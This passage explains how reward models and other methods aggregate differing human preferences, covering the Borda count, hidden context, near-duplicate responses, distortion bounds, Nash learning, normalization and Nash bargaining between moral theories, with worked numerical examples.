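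So a real reward model approximates the Borda count at best. A small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues provides some evidence that it does. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option *a* below 0.8 was worth *a* to everyone, while an option *a* of 0.8 or more was worth 2*a* to half the population and nothing to the other half. Either way the average value is *a*, so 1 is the best option on average. But half the population ranks it tied for last, which gives it a Borda score of 0.55, the same as an option worth 0.45 to everyone. The utilities that the model learned closely followed the Borda count, not the averages.

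### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who is answering. In their main example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. The high-income students mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

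That example has a majority on the wrong side, but a majority isn't necessary. In their worked case, the utilities of three options are as follows:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | **6** | **2.8** | **2** |
| **Borda score** | **0.57** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

A has by far the highest average and beats B and C by 60% to 40% each. B still has the highest Borda score, because 90% of people prefer it to C. The averages assume that everyone's utilities share a unit, but A also comes first under range normalization, with 0.6 against 0.425 for B and 0.3 for C.

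Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. Its critics say this favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. For a medical default, the operator may want a response that few people object to. But in the case above, the compromise option leaves 60% of people with 3 instead of 10, and spares the 30% who prefer it a loss of 3.

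Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where the problem doesn't arise. If people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, then under a mild further condition, Borda count ranks the options in the same order as average utility. That assumption about deviations might hold for careless errors, but it fails when some options are more divisive than others, as they usually are when people have different values.

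Changing the algorithm can't fully solve this because, as Whitfill and Slocum noted, comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. An option worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest is better on average than one worth 0 to everyone. If the values were 1 and −3, it would be worse on average. People would split evenly in both cases, so comparisons alone can't distinguish them. This example doesn't establish how much average utility a reward model can lose in this way.

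As with range voting, people can gain by misreporting. If two of the nineteen people like Omar falsely rank asking below the referral, asking drops from 39 points to 37 and their favorite wins with 38.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a remedy called *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread indicates that the response's score depends on who is judging it or which standard they apply. A developer can choose cautiously by comparing responses by their scores at the bottom 1% of their distributions.

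The researchers tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They didn't give the reward model the standard, but the prompt often indicated which one applied. To hide the standard properly, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

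| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, choosing cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, choosing cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

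The best version scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but was two percentage points less accurate. All of the improvement came from choosing cautiously, because without that step both new versions did worse than the standard model. The spread also helped to detect the problem. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined.

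This works well for jailbreaks because failing one standard should be enough to rule out a response, even if it does well on the other. It's less suited to weighing one person's strong preference against another's mild one, because it counts disagreement against a response regardless of who cares more. In the three-option example, 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so caution would push the choice further towards B.

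### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda count measures gaps by counting options, so adding a second wording of the same response can change the result. In the next table, the 29 people rank the assistant's three defaults again, but one default sometimes comes in two wordings. Half of each group prefers one wording and half prefers the other.

| Candidates | Points for asking | Points for stating |
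|---|---|---|
| One wording of each default | 39 | 38 |
| Two wordings of the referral | 68 | 57 |
| Two wordings of asking | 53.5 each | 57 |

If a second wording of the referral is added, all 29 people rank it below asking, but only the nineteen rank it below stating. If a second wording of asking is added instead, stating gains 19 points and each wording of asking gains only 14.5, so stating wins. An operator could therefore make a response lose by including more versions of it.

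Near-identical candidates are fairly rare in elections. But a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, and as Halpern and colleagues point out, sampling from it produces many versions that differ only in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions depends on the language model and how developers filtered its output, so it is weak evidence of what people want.

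Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust if, after a near copy of a response is added, the response and its copy get nearly equal scores and the other scores hardly change. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit is not robust and propose a weighted version that is. A response's weight is the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The fitting procedure multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses.

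In their example, three points at corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the last point at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the original 0.025. That split is very uneven, but the important figure is their total of 0.42, which is not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. If the two wordings of asking similarly shared one default's weight, asking would regain its narrow lead over stating.

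Procaccia and colleagues also ran a case study with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near copies to the data, the standard method's top-scoring topic changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed about the same. The researchers don't claim that this shows how common the problem is, and they note that real descriptions of Paris might not divide neatly into topics.

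The weighted method relies on a measure of similarity, usually the distance between numerical representations of the text. The proof assumes that everyone values nearby responses about equally. But two medical answers that differ only in a decimal point might be close together on this measure, though one gives a safe dose and the other a fatal one. The weights also favor isolated responses, because a strange answer with no neighbors can be the closest candidate to a large part of the space. The operator no longer has to remove duplicates, but has to decide which differences matter. Tarsney raised the same difficulty about a measure over options.

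### Labels reduced to a majority

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1, and its average over the other responses is the share of majority contests that y wins. The reward model now ranks responses by the *Copeland rule*, which counts those wins. (A response that wins every contest would get an infinite score, so the fit needs a penalty on large scores.)

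In the group of 29, stating wins two contests, asking wins one and the referral wins none, so the verdict changes from asking to stating. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example with three options, the Copeland rule picks A, which happens to have the highest average utility too. If the 60% who like A best valued it at 3.1 instead of 10, A would still win the same contests, even though its average would fall to 1.86, the lowest of the three.

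The rule discards even the size of the majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%. It also removes the only way the Borda count let a minority show strength of preference. If the ninety users of the medical assistant rank asking immediately below stating, stating wins every contest that asking wins, plus the one between them. This holds even if the other ten users rank a hundred options between the two.

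## Which scale a reward model uses when labels are pooled

Most of the Borda count examples above assumed that people always pick the option they prefer. Real choices are noisy, and how consistently a person picks one option over another carries some information about how strongly they prefer it. But without a record of who made each comparison, even many comparisons generally don't reveal which response has the highest average utility.

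### Two populations with the same labels

Suppose the medical assistant's operator asks users whether the assistant should ask first or state the figures at once, and records only their choices. The table describes two possible populations of a hundred users. Everyone is assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same amount of noise, so a choice rate of 95% always means a utility gap of 2.94.

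| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Ten users pick asking | 95% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Ninety users pick asking | 45% of the time | 55% of the time |
| Share of all labels for asking | 50% | 50% |
| Total gap in favor of asking | 29.4 − 18.1 = 11.4 | 18.1 − 29.4 = −11.4 |

Asking has the higher average utility in the first population, and stating has the higher average utility in the second. But in both populations half the labels favor asking, so the operator could never determine from more data of this kind which population the labels came from.

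The labels cancel out because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. In both populations, the ten users' gap is almost fifteen times as large as the ninety users' gap, but it moves their choices only nine times as far from 50% (45 points compared with 5). Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for any choice rule that isn't linear.

A majority of labels can favor the worse response. If the ninety users in the first population picked stating 58% of the time, stating would win 52.7% of the labels, but asking would have the larger total, 29.4 to 29.0.

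*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof. In any population, one can multiply everyone's utilities by 100 and then replace 99% of the people with people who are indifferent to everything. The average utility of each response stays the same, but at least 99% of the labels are now coin tosses. Larger numbers bring the labels arbitrarily close to pure noise. Therefore, no method can be guaranteed, with any fixed number of labels, to rank responses by average utility more reliably than random guessing.

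### The scale that pooling creates

For a single pair of responses, each person's influence on the pooled labels is how far the rate at which they choose one response over the other is from 50%. This puts people on a common scale that nobody chose.

| Utility gap | Points above 50% | Points per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 23 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 15 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 6 |

Pooled labels behave like a sum of utilities among people who care only a little, because weak preferences count almost in proportion to their size. But all strong preferences count for about 50 points, so the labels behave like a majority vote among people who care a lot.

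The cap is a serious problem for small groups. Ten users who always pick asking contribute 500 points. Ninety users who pick stating 55.6% of the time contribute just as many, and above that rate the ninety win however much the ten care. Omar picked stating 73% of the time in the earlier example, so ninety users like him would outweigh the ten.

With more than two responses, the result also depends on how often each one appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which half the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. If the third makes up 2% of the responses in the comparisons and the other two are equally common, the second also gets the highest fitted score. If the third makes up 4%, the first gets the highest fitted score instead.

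To see how often this might matter, they took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys in the United States and estimated how much different groups of respondents favored each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons changed the ranking of answers for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. The 20% is only a rough guide because the data were survey answers rather than language model responses. But the disagreements came from real respondents, and small samples can't explain the changes because the simulation had unlimited data.

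### How much average utility a method can lose

If nobody can find the best response for certain, the next question is how bad the chosen one might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer it with a measure from voting theory. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what the method achieves from limited preference data:

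distortion = maximum over populations of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the method's result).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users might get only a third of what was possible. The definition assumes unlimited labels, so distortion measures the loss from information missing in the comparisons and excludes errors due to small samples.

A ratio of utilities requires a scale, so Gölz and colleagues impose one. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap u(x) − u(y) multiplied by the same β. A higher β means people more reliably pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. If they do so 99% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

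When each user gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

The proof uses a population much like the first one above. Suppose the assistant has a hundred possible defaults and a hundred users. Ten users value asking at 1 and every other default at 0. The other ninety value asking at 0 and every other default at 0.068. With β at 2.94, every comparison between two defaults splits evenly, so no method can distinguish asking from the other ninety-nine defaults. Any method will almost certainly pick a default with an average utility of 0.061, while asking has an average of 0.1. The ratio of the two averages is 1.63. The formula gives 1.64, which is the limit as the minority shrinks and the majority's preference weakens.

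### Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use a reward model to give each response a single score. It sets up a game between two policies, each of which assigns a probability to every possible response. One response is drawn from each policy, and a policy wins when a person prefers its response. The goal of training is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

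If one response beats every other head to head, Nash learning always gives that response. Otherwise it picks among several at random, with set probabilities. In the earlier example with groups of 40, 30 and 30 people, B beat A by 70 to 30, C beat B by 70 to 30, and A beat C by 60 to 40. Nash learning would give A 40% of the time, C 40% and B 20%. No other policy would be preferred to that mixture more than half the time.

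Nash learning and the Nash product are both named after John Nash but otherwise have little in common. Because Nash learning uses only the share of people who prefer one response to another, it has no fallback outcome, does not multiply people's utilities, and is subject to the same 50-point cap as other methods that use pooled labels.

Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, and the proof is short. Let L be the slope of the choice curve at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β, which is smaller because the curve flattens. For any one user, the chance of preferring x to y is at most

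1/2 + β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

Averaging over users replaces each utility with an average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So L times the Nash policy's average is at least ℓ times the highest average. The ratio of the highest average to the Nash policy's is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

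Standard training chooses the Borda winner if nothing restrains it. The proof of its upper bound uses the same inequality twice, so the bound is the square of that number. Gölz and colleagues also prove that standard training always has higher distortion than Nash learning. Their formulas give the following values.

| How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Standard training |
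|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.96 to 2.68 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 5.15 to 11.97 |

More reliable choices lead to larger losses because someone who always picks their preferred response gives the same labels whether they care a lot or a little. Noise helps because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak, so their labels give some indication of how strong it is.

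The figures for standard training also apply to direct preference optimization and to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Another model on the list could in principle be several times more useful to the average user than the top-ranked one. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how large the losses are in practice.

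### Staying close to the original model

Developers normally penalize a language model during training for moving too far from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a limit on the distance, then compare each method with the best policy within that limit.

Nash learning has the same bound. Standard training does much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially in β. An example loosely based on the proof has three responses and users who are 99% reliable, in the sense used in the table above.

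| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 98% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | **0.098** | **0.02** | **0.98** |
| **Share of comparisons won against C** | **2.5%** | **3.0%** | – |

C is clearly best, and standard training would pick it if it could. But suppose the original model almost never produces C, so every policy within the limit has to choose mostly between A and B. Suppose also that C makes up 98% of the responses in the comparison data, which came from another model. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often people choose them over C. B does slightly better because its few supporters nearly always choose it over C, so standard training picks B, even though A would have given users almost five times as much utility on average. Nash learning would pick A, which wins about 60% of direct comparisons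 with B.

The example requires a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match, which is probably the more important case for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses. They prove that standard training's distortion has no limit if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. They mention that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, though they don't show that this has distorted its rankings.

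### What depends on the imposed scale

The result for the two populations at the start doesn't depend on the limits of 0 and 1. Pooled labels from a curved choice rule can't determine the average of people's utilities, whatever common unit those utilities have. The other results depend on the imposed scale in three ways.

The guarantees depend on the upper limit on utilities. Raising that limit to 10 without changing β would have the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the guarantee for Nash learning at β = 4.6 would go from 2.34 to about 23. Without an upper limit, there would be no guarantee.

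The ratios also depend on the zero point. In the example with a hundred defaults, the averages were 0.1 and 0.061. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities wouldn't change any choice or any difference between utilities, but it would lower the ratio from 1.63 to 1.04. Summing utilities doesn't require a common zero, but distortion does because it is a ratio, so "half of the achievable utility" has no meaning until someone decides what zero utility represents.

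Finally, the shared β determines which response counts as best. If the ninety users in the first population pick stating only 55% of the time because they answer carelessly, and they care as much as the ten do, then stating is better by 90 to 10. Range normalization over the two options would give the same result. Gölz and colleagues assume less than range normalization does, since they don't require anyone's utilities to reach 0 or 1, so the ninety can have a gap of only 0.068. But that freedom is useful only if a given choice rate reflects the same utility gap for everyone. Their results therefore show how badly a method can do on a scale that uses noise as the unit, but not that Nash learning would keep its advantage on another scale.

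### A second label from the same person

Labels become more informative if the developer knows which ones came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues propose pairing each label with only one more from the same annotator. They train a model on these pairs to estimate how likely a person is to give the same answer twice, which shows how much people differ.

For example, suppose half of the users pick the first of two responses 85% of the time, and the other half pick it 45% of the time. The pooled share is 65%, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a gap of 0.62, but the true average gap is 0.77. If everyone had the same choice rate, a person's two labels would both favor the first response 42.25% of the time (0.65 squared). The actual figure is 46.25%, and the extra 4 points equal the variance in choice rates between people.

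Shirali and colleagues use that variance to correct the formula. If m is the average gap, V is the variance of people's gaps and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, the pooled share is approximately

σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V.

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the pooled share towards 50% and makes the average gap look smaller than it is. Solving for m with the estimated variance gives 0.77, which is correct to two decimal places.

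The correction can't distinguish the two populations described at the start, though. In both, a user's two labels would both favor asking 27.25% of the time and both favor stating 27.25% of the time. The operator would learn that users differ, but not which side has the strong preferences. Three labels per person on this question would distinguish the populations, because all three would favor asking 16.8% of the time in the first and 15.0% in the second.

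Two labels per person can be enough if they are about different responses and preferences have a simple structure. Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of types under mild conditions. The developer could then maximize whatever measure of welfare seemed right, including ones that favor the worst off.

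Shirali and colleagues ran a simulation with forty possible responses and three equally common types of user. Direct preference optimization favored the response halfway between the favorites of two types, although average utility was highest near those two favorites. The corrected method chose a response with the highest average utility. Because the simulation used artificial preferences and a lot of data, it shows that the correction can work but not how well it would work for a real assistant.

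### Learning only from agreement

Shirali and colleagues show that if the developer knows everyone's type and can have one person of each type label every pair of responses, the developer can learn the average exactly without training separate reward models. The method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

This works because odds multiply. Suppose two types pick stating 70% of the time and a third picks asking 90% of the time, so pooled labels are tied at 50%. All three pick asking with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081, and all three pick stating with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.50, which is exactly the sum of the three utility gaps. Unanimous verdicts therefore favor asking, which has the higher total utility.

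The method's drawback is that it discards the 87% of pairs on which the types disagree. If each of the hundred users in the first population were a separate type, all hundred would agree less than once in 10^31 comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on labels can't improve on this by using some of the disagreements as well. Any such method that is *consistent*, meaning that it reaches the right answer given unlimited data, has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. It therefore can't be *sample-efficient*, meaning that it can't make good use of the data it has. The theorem covers methods that evaluate a pair of responses using only the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give them.

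They also tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model. For this test, they relabeled a dataset from Anthropic to represent three artificial types of user, who preferred short, medium and long conversations respectively.

| Agreement with the true average | Ordinary labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Direct preference optimization | 67.4% | 71.7% |

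The improvement is real, but it probably overstates how much the method would help in practice. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing simulated labels until all three types agreed, so they kept pairs that a real developer would lose. People with preferences this opposed would rarely agree, however often the developer asked them.

### One model for each person

Shirali and colleagues instead suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the average to label new training data. This method uses disagreements and can reach the right answer, but it requires enough data on each type and takes more resources to train and store the models.

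They argue that an average, possibly a weighted one, is the only sensible way to combine the scores. Choices reveal each type's scores only up to an added constant, so the combined ranking must not change when someone adds a different constant to each type's scores. Under weak assumptions, only weighted sums have this property. This rules out multiplying the scores or maximizing the lowest one. (A product of gains over a fallback outcome isn't covered by the argument, since subtracting the fallback's score removes the constant.)

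The argument allows for an unknown zero point but treats the unit as known, because it assumes that all types have the same noise. If noise could differ between types, choices wouldn't determine the weights either. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because such weights treat people equally, but they acknowledge that the choice of weights is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

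In 2018, Noothigattu and co-authors fitted a model to each person's answers in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and then averaged the models. When each model is a weighted sum of features, averaging the coefficients gives the same result as averaging the utilities, so people with larger coefficients count more in the average.

Suppose Dana's fitted coefficients are 2 for gentleness and 1 for completeness, and Omar's are 1 and 2. Compared with stating, asking first adds one unit of gentleness and removes one unit of completeness, so it is worth +1 to Dana and −1 to Omar, and the average is zero. If Omar then answers more carefully, with half as much noise, his coefficients double to 2 and 4. Asking is now worth −2 to him, so the average favors stating. Scaling each person's coefficients to add up to 1, as in the heart-transplant study, would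 restore the tie.

Separate models remove the cap on strong preferences. For the first population described at the start, they would recover gaps of 2.94 for the ten and 0.20 for the ninety, and asking would win by 29.4 to 18.1. But this requires many labels from each person. Someone with a strong preference might pick asking in every one of twenty comparisons, which would make the best-fitting gap infinite. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing large coefficients, and the size of the penalty determines how much a very strong preference can count.

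### Dividing rewards by their spread

Scales can change again during reinforcement learning, when the developer trains the language model on the rewards. Some methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divide rewards by their standard deviation. Whether this division changes how much each person counts depends on when it happens.

Suppose the rewards are the utilities of the group with ten people like Dana and nineteen like Omar. If the developer adds them up first, asking gets 69, stating 57 and the referral 26. Dividing these totals by the same standard deviation doesn't change their order, so asking wins. If the developer instead divides each person's rewards by that person's own standard deviation before adding them up, the developer is using variance normalization over the three responses, and stating wins. Similarly, when a developer combines separate rewards for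 helpfulness, safety and style, dividing each by its own standard deviation gives more weight to whichever reward varied least among the responses.

Even when the developer adds up the rewards first, dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt changes how much the prompts count relative to each other. With two responses to each prompt, this works like a narrow reference set, in that a gap of 0.05 between two typefaces has the same effect as a gap of 5 between two ways of discussing a diagnosis. This matters because the language model can't learn the best response to every prompt independently. One set of parameters produces all its responses, and the penalty for moving away from the original model applies to all of them, so training sometimes has to favor one prompt at the expense of another. When it does, the division shifts influence from people who care about the diagnosis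 to people who care about the typeface.

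## Rules that need no normalization, and the search for a shared unit

Range and variance normalization choose a unit for each person, and reward models inherit one from how consistently people choose. The *Nash product* doesn't need a unit. It multiplies everyone's gains over a fixed fallback outcome d, and the option with the largest product wins:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(d)).

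The rule considers only options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, since otherwise two losses could multiply to a positive number. If we replace u₁ with au₁ + b, where a is positive, the first person's gain becomes (au₁(x) + b) − (au₁(d) + b) = a(u₁(x) − u₁(d)). This multiplies every option's product by a, so the order of the options stays the same.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, illustrate the difference with a two-player game. They measure how much welfare is lost when players act for themselves by dividing the best achievable welfare by the welfare the players actually reach. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change what either player does, but it raises this ratio from 1.5 to 1.625 if welfare is the sum of payoffs. If welfare is the Nash product, the ratio stays at 2.25.

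### What takes the place of the unit

Dana's utilities for asking first and stating at once are 5 and 0, and Omar's are 1 and 3. Suppose that if the operator can't settle on either default, the assistant ends the conversation, which is worth −5 to Dana and −2 to Omar. It could instead send a leaflet of general survival figures, which is worth −5 to Dana and 0 to Omar.

| | Ask first | State at once |
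|---|---|---|
| Dana's gain over either fallback | 10 | 5 |
| Omar's gain over ending the conversation | 3 | 5 |
| **Product** | **30** | **25** |
| Omar's gain over the leaflet | 1 | 3 |
| **Product** | **10** | **15** |

Moving from asking to stating halves Dana's gain with either fallback, so stating wins only if the move more than doubles Omar's gain. The move multiplies his gain by 1.67 when the fallback is ending the conversation, so asking wins, and by 3 when the fallback is the leaflet, so stating wins. The Nash product counts each change as a proportion of the person's gain over the fallback, so the choice of fallback affects how much each person's change counts, as the choice of units does in a sum.

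As a result, people who need an agreement less have more influence. If Omar had a sister who was a doctor, he might value ending the conversation at 0 instead of −2, and the assistant would then do as he prefers. That makes sense in a negotiation, where people can walk away. It seems much less reasonable for a medical assistant, because the users who depend on it most would have the least influence. Omar could also get his way by falsely claiming not to mind if the conversation ended.

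### Bargaining between moral theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash product to moral theories. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory, so a theory with 60% credence and a gain of x contributes x^0.6. Splitting a theory into two versions that agree about everything makes no difference. If the versions here have 20% and 40% credence, they contribute x^0.2 × x^0.4 = x^0.6.

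In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend their own bargaining approach, partly because it avoids comparisons between theories. A variant of one of their cases shows why avoiding them is attractive. Floodwater has trapped ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer gives equal credence to the view that all the animals' lives have the same value and the view that a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, and blocking neither saves half of each group. If each view controlled half the rescuer's bricks, the rescuer would partly block both shafts, which would kill all the animals. The table uses that outcome as the fallback.

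| | Equal value | Canaries worth a quarter | Sum, giraffe's life as unit | Sum, canary's life as unit | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Block neither shaft | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 112.5 |

The sum favors the canaries if the two views agree on the value of a giraffe's life, but it favors the giraffes if they agree on the value of a canary's life. The Nash product favors blocking neither shaft in both cases.

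But most cases lack the natural fallback that this one has. Theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if a negotiation between them failed. As a possible fallback, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory the value of its own worst option, even if no single option is worst for all of them. They also consider a lottery over the theories' favorite options, weighted by credence, and doing nothing.

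Using the worst option can let a hopeless option determine the result. In one example, a grant-maker has four applications and is unsure whether animals have moral status.

| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker has equal credence in both theories. Without the rat research, the worst values are 10 and 0, so eradication has a product of 5 × 9 = 45 and the other two have products of zero. (Taking square roots, as equal credences require, doesn't change the order.) If someone then submits the rat research, the worst values become −50 and 0. Cash transfers now win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, although neither theory ranks the new application above any other.

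Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options like the rat research when setting the fallback. They point out that normalization rules can do the same, so this doesn't give the Nash product an advantage.

The Nash product has a further problem when there are only two options and the fallback is each theory's worst option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the product is then highest for a lottery in which each option's chance equals the credence in the theory that prefers it. With the medical assistant's hundred users, the assistant would state the figures in 90% of conversations and ask first in 10%. The ten users who want to be asked first would get the same 10% whether they cared a little or a great deal, so the rule is insensitive to strength of preference in the kind of case where the operator wanted to consider it.

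The verdict also depends on whether someone makes decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has to decide whether to spend a charitable budget on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and the table lists the two theories' values in that order.

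| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two decisions, the rule requires her to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the rule requires her to let two die and prevent extinction, which is worth 9 on both theories. Splitting the problem therefore makes the result worse on both. Nobody can consider all their decisions at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect. An operator who sets an assistant's defaults one at a time would have the same problem.

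Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the rule favors compromise for the right reason. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise ever more slowly, so the rule ranks moderate gains on every theory above a large gain on one. Under the rule, someone torn between charities for poor people and for animals would split the money in proportion to credence, even if every dollar did as much good as the last. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this is how donors should respond in such cases. However, the Nash product is just as high if the donor tosses a suitably weighted coin and gives everything to one charity, because the logarithm applies to each theory's expected gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the coin.

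The rule can also let an improbable theory determine the choice. Suppose a donor has 99% credence in a theory that assigns 1 to helping humans, 0 to helping insects and −1,000 to the fallback. The donor has 1% credence in a theory that assigns 1 to helping insects and 0 to both helping humans and the fallback. Switching from humans to insects lowers the gain over the fallback by only 0.1% on the probable theory, from 1,001 to 1,000, but raises it from 0 to 1 on the other. The Nash product is therefore higher for helping insects.

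In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness is better, but in the abstract of the published paper (2024) they call this an open question.

### When a procedure reads the raw numbers

A procedure can depend on people's units even if its goal doesn't. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, studies how to assign scarce items to people or to AI shopping agents acting for them. Each agent reports how much weight it gives to features such as battery life and comfort. The procedure turns each report into a single score, scores the items similarly, and gives the top item to the agent with the highest score, the next item to the next agent, and so on. The goal is a high Nash product, with a randomly chosen item as everyone's fallback.

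In the version without normalization, an agent who doubles every weight also doubles its score, although the new report describes the same preferences. An agent with a positive score can therefore move up the queue by reporting larger numbers. In Aldridge's two-agent example, doubling one report changes the assignment and reduces the Nash product from a small positive number to zero. The best assignment stays the same, because the Nash product of the agents' true utilities doesn't depend on their units.

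Aldridge fixes this by dividing each report by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), so that only the relative weights matter. Agents can still gain by misstating the relative weights. In a simulation, ten agents competed for ten pairs of headphones, and the agent for a student on a budget ended up about 9.6 below its fallback when it reported honestly. A random search through 200,000 false reports found one that would have put it about 24.1 above its fallback.

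The fallback causes a problem here too. In another example, with three agents and three products, each of the six possible assignments leaves at least one agent with no gain over a random product. All six have a Nash product of zero, so the rule can't choose between them. This tends to happen when people want the same things, since not everyone can get a better product than average.

### Money as an outside yardstick

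Another approach is to look for something outside people's preferences to measure them all against, like the ice water and boiling water used for the thermometers. Money is the obvious candidate because people already use it to compare very different things, and amounts of it are easy to add up.

As with the labelers' stated amounts, the main objection is that measuring preferences in money gives the wishes of the rich more weight. If each of the ten users would pay $50 to have the assistant ask first, and each of the ninety would pay $5 to have it state the survival figures at once, asking wins by $500 to $450. If the incomes of the ninety doubled and they offered twice as much, stating would win by $900 to $500, even if they cared no more about the figures than before.

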